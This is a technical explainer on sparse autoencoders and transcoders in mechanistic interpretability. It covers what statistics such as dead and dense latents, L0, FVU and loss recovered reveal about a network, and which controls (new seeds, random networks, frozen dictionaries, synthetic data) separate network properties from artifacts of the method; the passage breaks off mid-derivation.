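# What Dead Latents, Dense Latents and Other Dictionary-Learning Statistics Say About a Neural Network

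## What a dictionary-learning run measures

Dictionary learning breaks a neural network's internal activity into parts. A researcher records the vectors of numbers that the network computes as it processes text, images or protein sequences, then trains a second, much simpler model to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set, called the dictionary. The most common form of the method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Dictionary learning belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behavior through its parts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of SAEs on language alone.

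Every training run also logs how many dictionary entries never switch on, how many switch on all the time, and how much of the network's activity the sums of entries fail to rebuild. These numbers only sometimes describe the network itself. To tell when they do, we need to know what the dictionary is trained to fit and how each number comes about.

### Activations, superposition and the hope

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of $d$ numbers for each one. In a transformer, the usual architecture, each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. Each part reads the vector and adds its result back, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write it out:

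$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \text{Attn}(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The vector is a running total of the earlier layers' outputs, and researchers call it the residual stream. An activation vector is the value, on one token, of this stream or of another intermediate quantity, such as an MLP's output.

Single coordinates of these vectors are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Suppose each feature has its own direction $w_i$, so that an activation vector is roughly $\sum_i a_i w_i$, where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. A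 space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. Using nearly perpendicular directions causes interference, meaning that one active feature looks like slight activity in others. The interference is small if only a few features are active at once.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this happening in tiny networks. They trained a model to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When every feature was always present, the model stored the two most important ones and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them along overlapping directions. They call it "very unclear" what to generalize from this to real networks.

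If activations are sums of a few directions from a long list, dictionary learning should be able to recover the list by searching for sparse sums. Bricken and colleagues tried this on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, using 8 billion recorded activation vectors. One entry in the resulting dictionary responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the entry was active. No neuron closely matched this entry; the most similar one fired on a mixture of non-English languages. Even so, they remained agnostic about whether networks are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

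Much of the literature uses "feature" both for an entry in the trained dictionary and for a variable the network supposedly represents. Using one word for both implies that they match, which is an open question. This report therefore calls the dictionary entry a *latent* and the network's own variable a *feature*.

### The equations

An SAE has one hidden layer. It takes an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries, computes the activations $z$ of its $n$ latents, and rebuilds $x$ from them:

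$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Row $i$ of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the pattern that switches latent $i$ on. Column $i$ of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that latent $i$ then adds to the reconstruction, in proportion to $z_i$. The bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a fixed offset that the encoder subtracts and the decoder restores. Training adjusts all of these to lower a loss of the form

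$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z),$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, $S$ is a penalty on having many active latents, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two.

The variants differ mainly in the nonlinearity $\sigma$ and the penalty. For example, four latents might have values of 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5 before the nonlinearity.

The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, so three of the four latents stay active. The penalty is the L1 norm, $S(z) = \sum_i |z_i|$, which pushes weak activations to zero but also reduces strong ones. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, call this shrinkage. Training can also lower the L1 penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder column to compensate, which changes neither the reconstruction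 nor which latents are active. Researchers prevent this by fixing the columns at length one.

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 2$, it keeps the 3.0 and the 1.2. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024), from OpenAI, brought TopK to language models. TopK needs no sparsity penalty, though in practice researchers add an auxiliary loss term to reactivate latents that have stopped firing.

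JumpReLU gives every latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. In the formula of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*,

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z\, H(z - \theta),$$

where $H$ is 1 for positive arguments and 0 for negative ones. A threshold of 1.5 on all four latents leaves only the 3.0, at full strength. The penalty here is the number of active latents itself. That count moves in steps and has no useful gradient, so training relies on an approximate one near the threshold.

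The choice of activation function affects how to read an average of 60 active latents in a log. In a TopK run with $k = 60$, the experimenter sets that number directly, whereas in a ReLU or JumpReLU run it depends on the penalty weight, the data and the activations.

None of these losses depends on what the network does next with $x$. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that optimizing for reconstruction and sparsity is different from recovering a particular underlying structure. In an extreme case described by Gao and colleagues, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading latents densely over the whole space, but it would have no interesting structure.

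A transcoder has the same parts and a different target. It reads the input of an MLP and learns to predict that MLP's output, so in the version that Dunefsky and colleagues trained the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1, \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

A transcoder is in effect a much wider MLP with a sparse hidden layer that stands in for the original. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) interprets each transcoder latent as a sign that the MLP performs some computation related to a concept, whereas an SAE latent at a single site signals only that the concept is present there. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes cross-layer transcoders as reading MLP inputs and training jointly to predict contributions to the outputs of all downstream MLPs.

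### The statistics, on an invented log

The log below is an invented example for an SAE trained on a language model's residual stream. The SAE is an ordinary size; *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) lists SAEs with 16,384 latents for a stream of 2,304 dimensions.

| Line of the log (invented) | Value |
|---|---|
| Dimensions of the activations, $d$ | 2,304 |
| Latents, $n$ | 36,864 |
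| Tokens in the evaluation sample, $T$ | 10,000,000 |
| Latents that never fired on the sample | 5,530 |
| Latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens | 37 |
| Average activation density of those 37 | 25% |
| Average number of active latents per token | 60 |
| Mean squared reconstruction error | 360 |
| Total variance of the activations | 2,000 |
| Next-token loss of the intact model | 2.50 |
| Loss with the SAE's reconstruction in place | 2.62 |
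| Loss with zeros in place of the activations | 12.50 |

The *expansion factor* is $n/d$, here $36{,}864 / 2{,}304 = 16$. It is purely a design choice, and Bricken and colleagues tried values from 1 to 256.

The *activation density* of latent $i$ is the share of tokens on which it is active:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[z_i(x_t) > 0\big]$$

Two of the headline numbers are the shares of latents at the extremes of this distribution. The *dead fraction* is the share with $p_i = 0$ over the sample, here $5{,}530 / 36{,}864$, or 15%. It depends on the length of the sample. The *dense fraction* is the share with $p_i > 0.1$, here $37 / 36{,}864$, or 0.1%.

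*L0* is the average number of latents active on a token, which is also the sum of all the densities:

$$L_0 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|z(x_t)\|_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

The second form lets us calculate how much of L0 comes from dense latents. In the invented log, the 37 dense latents contribute $37 \times 0.25 \approx 9$ to an L0 of 60. About 15% of the activity therefore comes from a thousandth of the dictionary, while the average living latent fires on roughly one token in 520. A dictionary with no dense latents could also have an L0 of 60, but its activity would be distributed rather differently.

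The *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU) divides the reconstruction error by the error of the laziest possible guess, which is to predict the mean activation $\bar{x}$ every time:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|_2^2}{\sum_t \|x_t - \bar{x}\|_2^2} = \frac{360}{2{,}000} = 0.18$$

For a transcoder, the MLP's true output replaces $x_t$ in both sums, and the transcoder's prediction replaces $\hat{x}_t$. The baseline in the denominator limits how informative the value is.

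*Loss recovered* looks at behavior instead. The researcher runs the language model with the reconstruction in place of the real activations and measures how much worse it gets at predicting the next token. With CE for that prediction loss (cross-entropy), the definition in the gated-SAE paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues is

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{SAE}} - \text{CE}_{\text{intact}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{intact}}} = 1 - \frac{0.12}{10.00} = 98.8\%.$$

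That looks excellent, largely because the denominator is so big. Zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any replacement recovers most of the lost performance. The same paper reports that Google's Gemma-7B has a loss of 2.54 when intact. Zeroing the residual stream at layer 20 raises the loss to 19.59, while zeroing only the MLP's output there raises it to 2.69. A dictionary that adds 0.1 to the loss would therefore score about 99% on the residual stream and about 31% on the MLP output. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure, yet the loss with the SAE in place matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Many papers, including *Jumping Ahead*, therefore prefer to report the increase in loss itself, which is 0.12 in the invented log.

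### Four places a number can come from

The first is **the training recipe**, which includes the width, the sparsity rule, the initialization, the learning rate, the number of steps and the random seed. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no countermeasures. After they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added the auxiliary loss for dead latents, only 7% were dead even in their largest dictionary. The recipe also includes the encoder, which has to choose the active latents in a single pass. Lamsiyah and colleagues point to work showing that it can do worse than a slower search run separately for each input.

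The random seed used in training can change which SAE scores best on a benchmark. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained four close variants of one SAE design on the same layer of a Gemma model, with three random seeds each. On several standard quality benchmarks, a different variant scored best for each seed.

**The data sample** affects every statistic above, because each is an average or a count over particular tokens. The Arabic-script latent, for example, would probably count as dead if measured on a few million tokens of Python code. At one site in Gemma-7B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found loss recovered above 100%, meaning that the model's loss was lower with the reconstruction than with the original activations. They traced this to their text, which differed from the data Google had used to train the model. On that text, replacing the activations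 at this site with their mean also lowered the loss.

**The geometry of the activations** means where the cloud of activation vectors is centered and how evenly it spreads over the available directions. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained SAEs with identical architecture, hyperparameters and auxiliary losses on different networks. Almost no latents died on the language model GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins. Since the training setup was the same, the difference must lie in the activations, and Simon and colleagues trace it to a few dimensions with large, nearly constant values. The 72% therefore reflects where AlphaFold3's activations sit, and does not show that AlphaFold3 represents few concepts.

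The fourth source is **the learned computation**, the variables that the network has learned to compute and that its later layers use. People usually want a statistic to measure this source, but it is the hardest to establish from a log, because the other three are always present and can produce similar numbers. For example, if 15% of latents are dead, the cause might be a poor initialization, a narrow sample of text, an off-center cloud of activations, a network with fewer features than the dictionary has room for, or some combination of these.

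### In the activations, or used by the network

Even if a number reflects something in the activations, and not just the recipe or the sample, the network may not use it. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a January 2025 post from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which help to describe their statistics, from features of the model, which its own computation relies on.

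The simplest of its examples is a network with two inputs that always happen to fall on some complicated curve. The network treats the inputs as independent, so it never uses the curve. The curve still appears in the activations, because they are transformed data and keep the data's regularities. A dictionary can therefore find it on every seed.

Some structure in the activations can also be a by-product of the computation. For example, an MLP with ten hidden neurons might learn to approximate $x^2$ and output a single number. Only one direction in its ten-dimensional hidden space affects the output, but the activations also vary along other directions, and the one that affects the output can't be identified from the activations alone.

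In the third example, which bears most directly on L0, a network represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read color and shape separately. An SAE with four latents could learn "blue", "red", "square" and "circle", with two active at a time, or it could learn one latent for each combination, with one active at a time. Both reconstruct perfectly, but the combinations have a lower sparsity penalty, so training favors them. The log would then show no error, no dead latents and the lowest possible L0, even though the dictionary had missed the two variables that the network uses.

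These are thought experiments, and how worrying they are depends on how often real networks resemble them. Two recent experiments suggest that the concern is justified. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a network built so that each MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors, which researchers can compare with a dictionary's directions. An SAE received only the MLP's outputs, while a transcoder also received the inputs. The transcoder's directions were much closer to the true vectors, with an average cosine similarity 52.6% higher than the SAE's. Information about the computation evidently helps, but it does not guarantee a match. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found that a substantial fraction of the active latents in late layers line up with single MLP neurons. Only those latents correspond stably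 to something in the MLP. The rest vary more between training runs and stay closer to their random starting values.

Evidence that the model uses a latent has to come from outside the reconstruction loss. When Bricken and colleagues subtracted the Arabic-script latent's contribution from the activations, the model got worse at predicting Arabic script. This was an independent check, because the SAE had not been trained on such downstream effects. But interventions can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which researchers pushed activations along a direction that combined two components. One tracked a concept but had no connection to the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The push changed the model's answer through a route the model had not been using.

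The weaker claim is enough for some purposes. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are most useful for proposing concepts nobody had specified, such as which features of news headlines predict engagement. A latent can do that even if the network doesn't use a matching variable, but a claim about how the network works needs evidence that it does.

The reader with 5,530 dead latents, 37 dense ones and an FVU of 0.18 can ask what would have to change for each number to change. A number might change with another seed, an extra loss term, different text or activations centered at zero, or it might change only if the network itself had learned something else.

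## Controls that separate the network from the method

Each of those changes is a control, in which the researcher alters one possible cause of a number, keeps the others fixed and checks whether the number changes. Suppose someone retrains the SAE from the invented log with a new random seed and gets an FVU of 0.18 again. The starting values did not produce the 0.18, but the sparsity rule, the text or the shape of the activation cloud still might have. Four comparisons cover most of the possible causes.

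| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A new random seed | That the result depends on the dictionary's starting values | Anything that the architecture, the loss or the data produces on every run |
| A randomly initialized network | That the result is evidence of learning, if the random network gives it too | Whether a result that does differ comes from computation or only from changed geometry |
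| A dictionary with frozen random parts | That a score is evidence of learned directions, if random ones earn it too | Whether full training found something that the score does not measure |
| Synthetic data with known features | That a good log guarantees recovery, if the same log can go with missed features | Whether real activations resemble the synthetic ones |

Other controls are specific to particular statistics. For dense latents, one control is to remove a subspace from the activations and retrain the dictionary. For claims about computation, one control is to measure how sparsely an MLP's input latents affect its output latents.

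### A new seed

Latents have no natural order, so latent 12 in one run may correspond to latent 9,004 in the next. To compare dictionaries, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one dictionary with exactly one in the other to maximize average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder row and matching by decoder column gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both cases.

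Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on an MLP in the small model Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of their latents, even though both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Across nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. On the much larger Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each shared 30%.

These percentages depend heavily on the training setup. The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose used a larger dictionary or allowed more active latents per token, and it rose with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Earlier work with smaller ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of latents were shared.

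Aggregate statistics can vary far less across seeds than the latents behind them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained the same SAE on Google's Gemma-2-2B with three seeds and got an explained variance of 0.852, with a standard deviation of 0.001. Many different dictionaries can reconstruct about equally well, so this agreement doesn't show that the three runs found the same dictionary. A dead fraction or an FVU that repeats across seeds is a reproducible property of the whole set-up, but labels for individual latents need a separate check.

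A latent that fails to recur is not necessarily noise. Paulo and Belrose found one that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An automatic test rated its description 0.865 out of 1, although its partner in the other dictionary had a cosine of only 0.10 with it. More seeds also help to show what the unstable latents have in common. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent of one run had a close match in the other 95. The average was about 75%. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. (The 75% does not contradict the 42%, because the two studies differ in model, site, dictionary size and matching rule.)

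The unstable latents contributed little individually. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for their rarer and weaker activity, and still did less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. But as a group, the unstable latents occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. A classifier trained to recognize them from their decoder columns in one SAE worked about as well on another. This suggests that training reliably finds the same subspace for these latents but chooses their individual directions within it more or less arbitrarily.

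Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, started from the same random seed, so two of those SAEs may look alike partly because they began alike. The effect could be substantial, since Korznikov and colleagues observed a JumpReLU SAE that had reached an explained variance of 0.80 (of a final 0.86) after 5% of training, while most of its decoder columns still pointed close to their random starting directions.

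Even perfect agreement between independent seeds may result from the method rather than the network. In the thought experiment with colored shapes, every seed would learn the same four combinations.

### A network that has learned nothing

To find out whether a statistic depends on what a network has learned, a researcher can compute it on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

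- the ordinary trained model;
- "Step-0", the model's actual weights before any training;
- a re-randomized model, in which Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance replaces every weight matrix;
- a re-randomized model that keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and the matching output weights;
- a noise control, which keeps all the trained weights but gives each token a fresh random input vector every time it occurs, so that no word has a consistent representation.

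The main measure was auto-interpretability. A language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a description of it. The same model then uses the description to judge whether the latent fired on marked tokens in other text. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and its three random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Explained variance and the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions showed a similar pattern, with the random models generally closer to the trained one than to the noise control. On Pythia-160M, this ordering held for expansion factors from 16 to 128.

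The auto-interpretability gap was wider in the smallest models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who could distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one by such scores. Loss recovered can't be used in this comparison, because a random model predicts text very poorly with or without the SAE, which leaves no performance to recover.

Why would a random network look sparse and interpretable? One reason is that its input already is. Each position in a text holds one token out of tens of thousands, and most concepts are absent most of the time. Suppose the input is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ has few nonzero entries, the columns of $D$ are directions and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

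$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon,$$

which is again a sum of a few directions, with the same $z$. Random weights change the directions and keep the sparsity. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random MLPs make their inputs look sparser, even when those inputs are pure Gaussian noise. They leave open which effect matters more in a transformer.

The trained and random models did differ in what their latents responded to. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's strongest activations spread over different tokens. It is zero if all the activation falls on one token and grows as the activation spreads. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones, because most of their latents fired on one token or a handful. A latent at layer 20 of a re-randomized Pythia-6.9B fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions"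 and "Tony Stark". Only the trained model had latents that fired on many different tokens and whose descriptions still fitted them well. An average auto-interpretability score doesn't show this difference, since a latent that fires on a single word is easy to describe.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, compares TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents trained on one layer of Pythia-1B before and after the model's own training. It measures auto-interpretability and adds tests that use human labels. Sparse probing tests whether a simple classifier can identify a concept, such as a person's profession, from one or a few latents. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that conflates profession with gender, zeroes the latents most closely tied to gender and tests whether the classifier then predicts profession more accurately. The SAEs on the trained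 model did significantly better on both tests. Those on the random model did about as well as raw activation values, or worse. Auto-interpretability scores were only slightly higher for the trained model.

On one labeled test, targeted probe perturbation, the SAEs on the random model scored higher than those on the trained model. This test zeroes the latents most relevant to one class and checks whether accuracy falls for that class alone. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into the result, because the test measures changes in accuracy within one model and the random model's classifiers start from a much lower level. The same warning applies, more weakly, to the tests that favored the trained model. A classifier that uses the whole residual stream reaches 94% on the trained model and 84% on the random one, so the trained model's activations are already easier to classify, and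 some of its SAEs' advantage must come from that difference. The 84% accuracy on the random model also means that activations that merely preserve the input words are enough for quite accurate classification.

The comparison covers one layer of one model, so it doesn't establish how well labeled tests separate trained from random networks in general. It does show that the failure Heap and colleagues found is specific to certain metrics. They don't claim more than this, and they say explicitly that SAEs may well capture information from trained transformers that random ones lack.

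When a statistic differs between a trained and a random network, the cause may still be geometry. The two re-randomized models, which keep the scale of the trained weights, resembled the trained model more closely than Step-0 did, most clearly in the L1 norms for larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect that weight scale explains the difference. A researcher who used Step-0 as the only control could mistake a change in scale for a learned concept. Running both kinds of random network avoids this error, but training can also move the center of the activations or stretch them along a few dimensions, and neither kind reproduces those changes.

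### A dictionary with frozen parts

Instead of removing what the network has learned, Korznikov and colleagues restricted what the dictionary could learn. If a high score shows that an SAE has found meaningful directions, an SAE with random directions should score much lower. They tested this on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama 3 8B, with an expansion factor of 32 and three handicapped designs:

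- The *frozen decoder* has random decoder columns that never change. Only the encoder learns, so training decides when each latent fires but not what it adds to the reconstruction.
- The *frozen encoder* has random encoder rows. Training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder, but the pattern that switches each latent on stays random.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* starts with random columns and lets them turn, as long as each keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. That is an angle of up to 37 degrees.

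The table gives average scores over three seeds for one layer of Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 160. These SAEs use BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that selects the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so some tokens get more active latents than others. Probing accuracy uses a single latent, and chance is 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about an entity (such as the country Paris is in) without changing others (such as the language people speak there).

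| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Auto-interpretability, which they measured on a single run, was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.87 or 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

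Full training was significantly better than the baselines in most of the comparisons that Korznikov and colleagues ran, though they conclude from results like these that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. They ran 30 comparisons for each metric, covering five frozen variants, two architectures and three layers. The advantage of full training was significant in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for causal editing. With only three seeds on each side, the non-significant results are weak evidence of equality.

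The headline numbers also use the best baseline for each metric separately. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing, but neither reached both scores. Six of the ten editing comparisons that showed no significant difference involved the soft-frozen decoder. Against dictionaries with a strictly frozen part, full training won 20 of 24 comparisons on editing and 19 of 24 on probing.

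How random is a soft-frozen decoder? Take a starting direction $w_0$ and a feature direction $f$ that is perpendicular to it, as random directions in 2,304 dimensions nearly are. The column

$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,f$$

satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has practically no chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any column's starting direction, so no column could turn far enough to point exactly at it. But partial alignment is available to every column. The soft-frozen design therefore permits a good deal of learning. On the other hand, tightening the limit to 0.95, which by the same arithmetic allows a cosine of only 0.31, still left a probing accuracy of 0.637 and an editing score of 0.681.

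The frozen decoder does not fully match the trained SAE, but it kept nearly nine tenths of the trained SAE's probing advantage over chance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to scale, since among 73,728 latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by accident. A single-latent probing accuracy of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that training found a meaningful direction.

The frozen dictionaries also provide reference points for the statistics in a training log. An explained variance of 0.57 with random directions corresponds to an FVU of 0.43, which is a more demanding baseline than always predicting the mean. Korznikov and colleagues drew those directions to match the covariance of the activations; with uniformly random directions, the FVU was 0.57. Dead latents, defined as those that fired on fewer than one token in a million, were rare in every case: 0.1% with full training,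 0.5% with a frozen decoder and 1% with a frozen encoder. Since an encoder with random directions can keep 99% of its latents alive, a low dead fraction is not evidence that the latents are meaningful.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE design and reporting the gap for each metric. Training one SAE took them about twelve hours on one GPU. They did not test transcoders and don't assume the same gaps would appear there.

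### Data with known features

The true features of real activations are unknown, so nobody can count how many a dictionary missed. Synthetic data makes this count possible because its features are chosen in advance. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each artificial activation vector by adding up about 20 of them with random strengths. To give four SAE architectures the best chance of recovering these directions, they matched the settings to the data, using 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20.

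In the easier version, every feature was equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. (In a Matryoshka SAE, nested parts of the dictionary must each reconstruct the input.) For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

The harder version gave the features very unequal frequencies, from about 6% of samples down to about three in a million, because real latents also range from common to extremely rare. All four architectures now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Rare features contribute so little to the total variance that a dictionary can miss nearly all of them with little loss in explained variance.

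This example shows that a dictionary can have an FVU of 0.29, the right size and the right L0 and still miss more than 90% of the features, so the common inference from such statistics to feature recovery can fail. It also shows that two architectures trained on identical data can have nearly identical reconstruction error but differ in how well they recover the features.

This synthetic setting is hard, so its results don't show how often real SAEs fail this badly. It has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, or 20%, while the Gemma experiments had 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions, or 7%. Heap and colleagues built an easier synthetic set, with 512 features in 256 dimensions and about five active at a time, and ordinary ReLU SAEs recovered its features almost perfectly over a range of sparsity penalties. The near-perfect TopK result on the harder data shows that the data contained enough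 information to recover the features, so the data alone can't explain why the other three architectures failed.

Korznikov and colleagues used synthetic features that were independent of one another, whereas real features often occur together. The ranking held on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with more realistic correlations, where TopK again came closest to the true directions. It did not hold on Gemma, where the gap between frozen and fully trained versions of TopK was about as small as for the other architectures. They conclude that TopK's success was specific to the simplified data. Tests on synthetic data can show that a method fails even under favorable conditions, but success on them doesn't show that it will work on a real network.

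### Why passing a control is not the same as being used

The "blue square" latent from the thought experiment with colored shapes would recur on every seed. It might well disappear in a random network, because training created the representations of color and shape. A dictionary of random directions would probably reconstruct the activations worse than the learned one. These results would all be correct even though the network has no variable for blue squares. Each control rules out one rival explanation for the latent, but none tests what the later layers do with it.

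Interventions get closer to that. An experimenter can ablate a latent by setting its activation to zero, or steer with it by switching it on where it was off, and see how the network's output changes. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026) applied both to a toy network like those of Elhage and colleagues. The network compressed 32 features into eight dimensions and kept 22 of them. Bal trained two TopK SAEs on its activations, a good one with four active latents and a degraded one with 13, and matched each of the 22 features to the latent with the closest decoder column.

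The first check was whether each feature's best-matching latent fired when the feature was present. In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 best matches (77%) never did. In the good SAE, 2 of 22 (9%) never did, even though their cosines were above 0.999. Ablating a latent that is already at zero has no effect, so the SAE can't be using any of these latents to detect the matching feature.

In the abstract, Bal presents the 77% as a share of features that had passed a standard recovery threshold, a cosine of 0.90, but the paper identifies only one of the 17 as above it. Most were poor matches to begin with. When Bal repeated the experiment with stricter control over numerical randomness, 18 of the 22 features in the degraded SAE passed the threshold, and 3 of those 18 had latents that never fired. The good SAE again had 2 such features out of 22. The rerun is the fairer estimate of how often a good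 geometric match fails, though it covers only one seed per SAE. It also shows how unstable the degraded SAE was, since the same settings had earlier recovered only about 11% of the features.

The failures in the rerun arose where the toy network had stored two features as opposites, $w_i \approx -w_j$, to save space. The SAE learned one latent for each such pair. Bal's matching ignored the sign of the cosine, as is common, so the latent counted as a near-perfect match for both features. But an SAE's activations can't be negative, so the latent fired for one feature and never for the other. Tracking signs when matching would have caught all five cases.

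Steering the same latents gave a different result. Pushing one of them in the negative direction raised the output for the feature it never responded to by about 310 times the average change in the other outputs. Because the latent's direction could control a feature the latent did not detect, a successful steering experiment is poor evidence that a latent tracks the variable it can influence.

Ablating the "blue square" latent would change the output of the colored-shapes network because the latent's direction contains both blue and square. This would show that the direction matters, but not that the network represents "blue square" as a single feature. Testing whether the latent's effect on later layers splits into separate color and shape effects would be more informative than measuring the size of the change.

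Bal also tried the procedure on a public SAE for GPT-2, using 83 concepts such as astronomy and beekeeping. Because the true features were unknown, Bal estimated each concept's direction from the average difference between activations on sentences with and without it, and lowered the matching threshold to a cosine of 0.5. Seven concepts passed, but for one of them the matching latent never fired on sentences about the concept. Seven is too few to estimate how often this happens. Still, checking whether a latent fires only requires running the encoder on suitable text, so it is a sensible first test for any latent that someone proposes to name.

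## Counting dead latents and bringing them back

A latent that never fires on any text would fail that first test for every concept. But an experiment can only show that a latent didn't fire within a certain number of tokens, and the number used in published work varies a hundredfold.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and counted a latent as dead if it did not activate over 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues used the same window. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used 1 million samples of artificial data. Researchers also use windows to choose which latents to revive during training. One method in Anthropic's informal research notes, *Circuits Updates* (January 2024), uses 2 million tokens. Bricken and colleagues used 12,500 training steps of 8,192 activation vectors each, or about 102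 million vectors.

Suppose a latent fires on each token with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that it stays silent for $T$ tokens is

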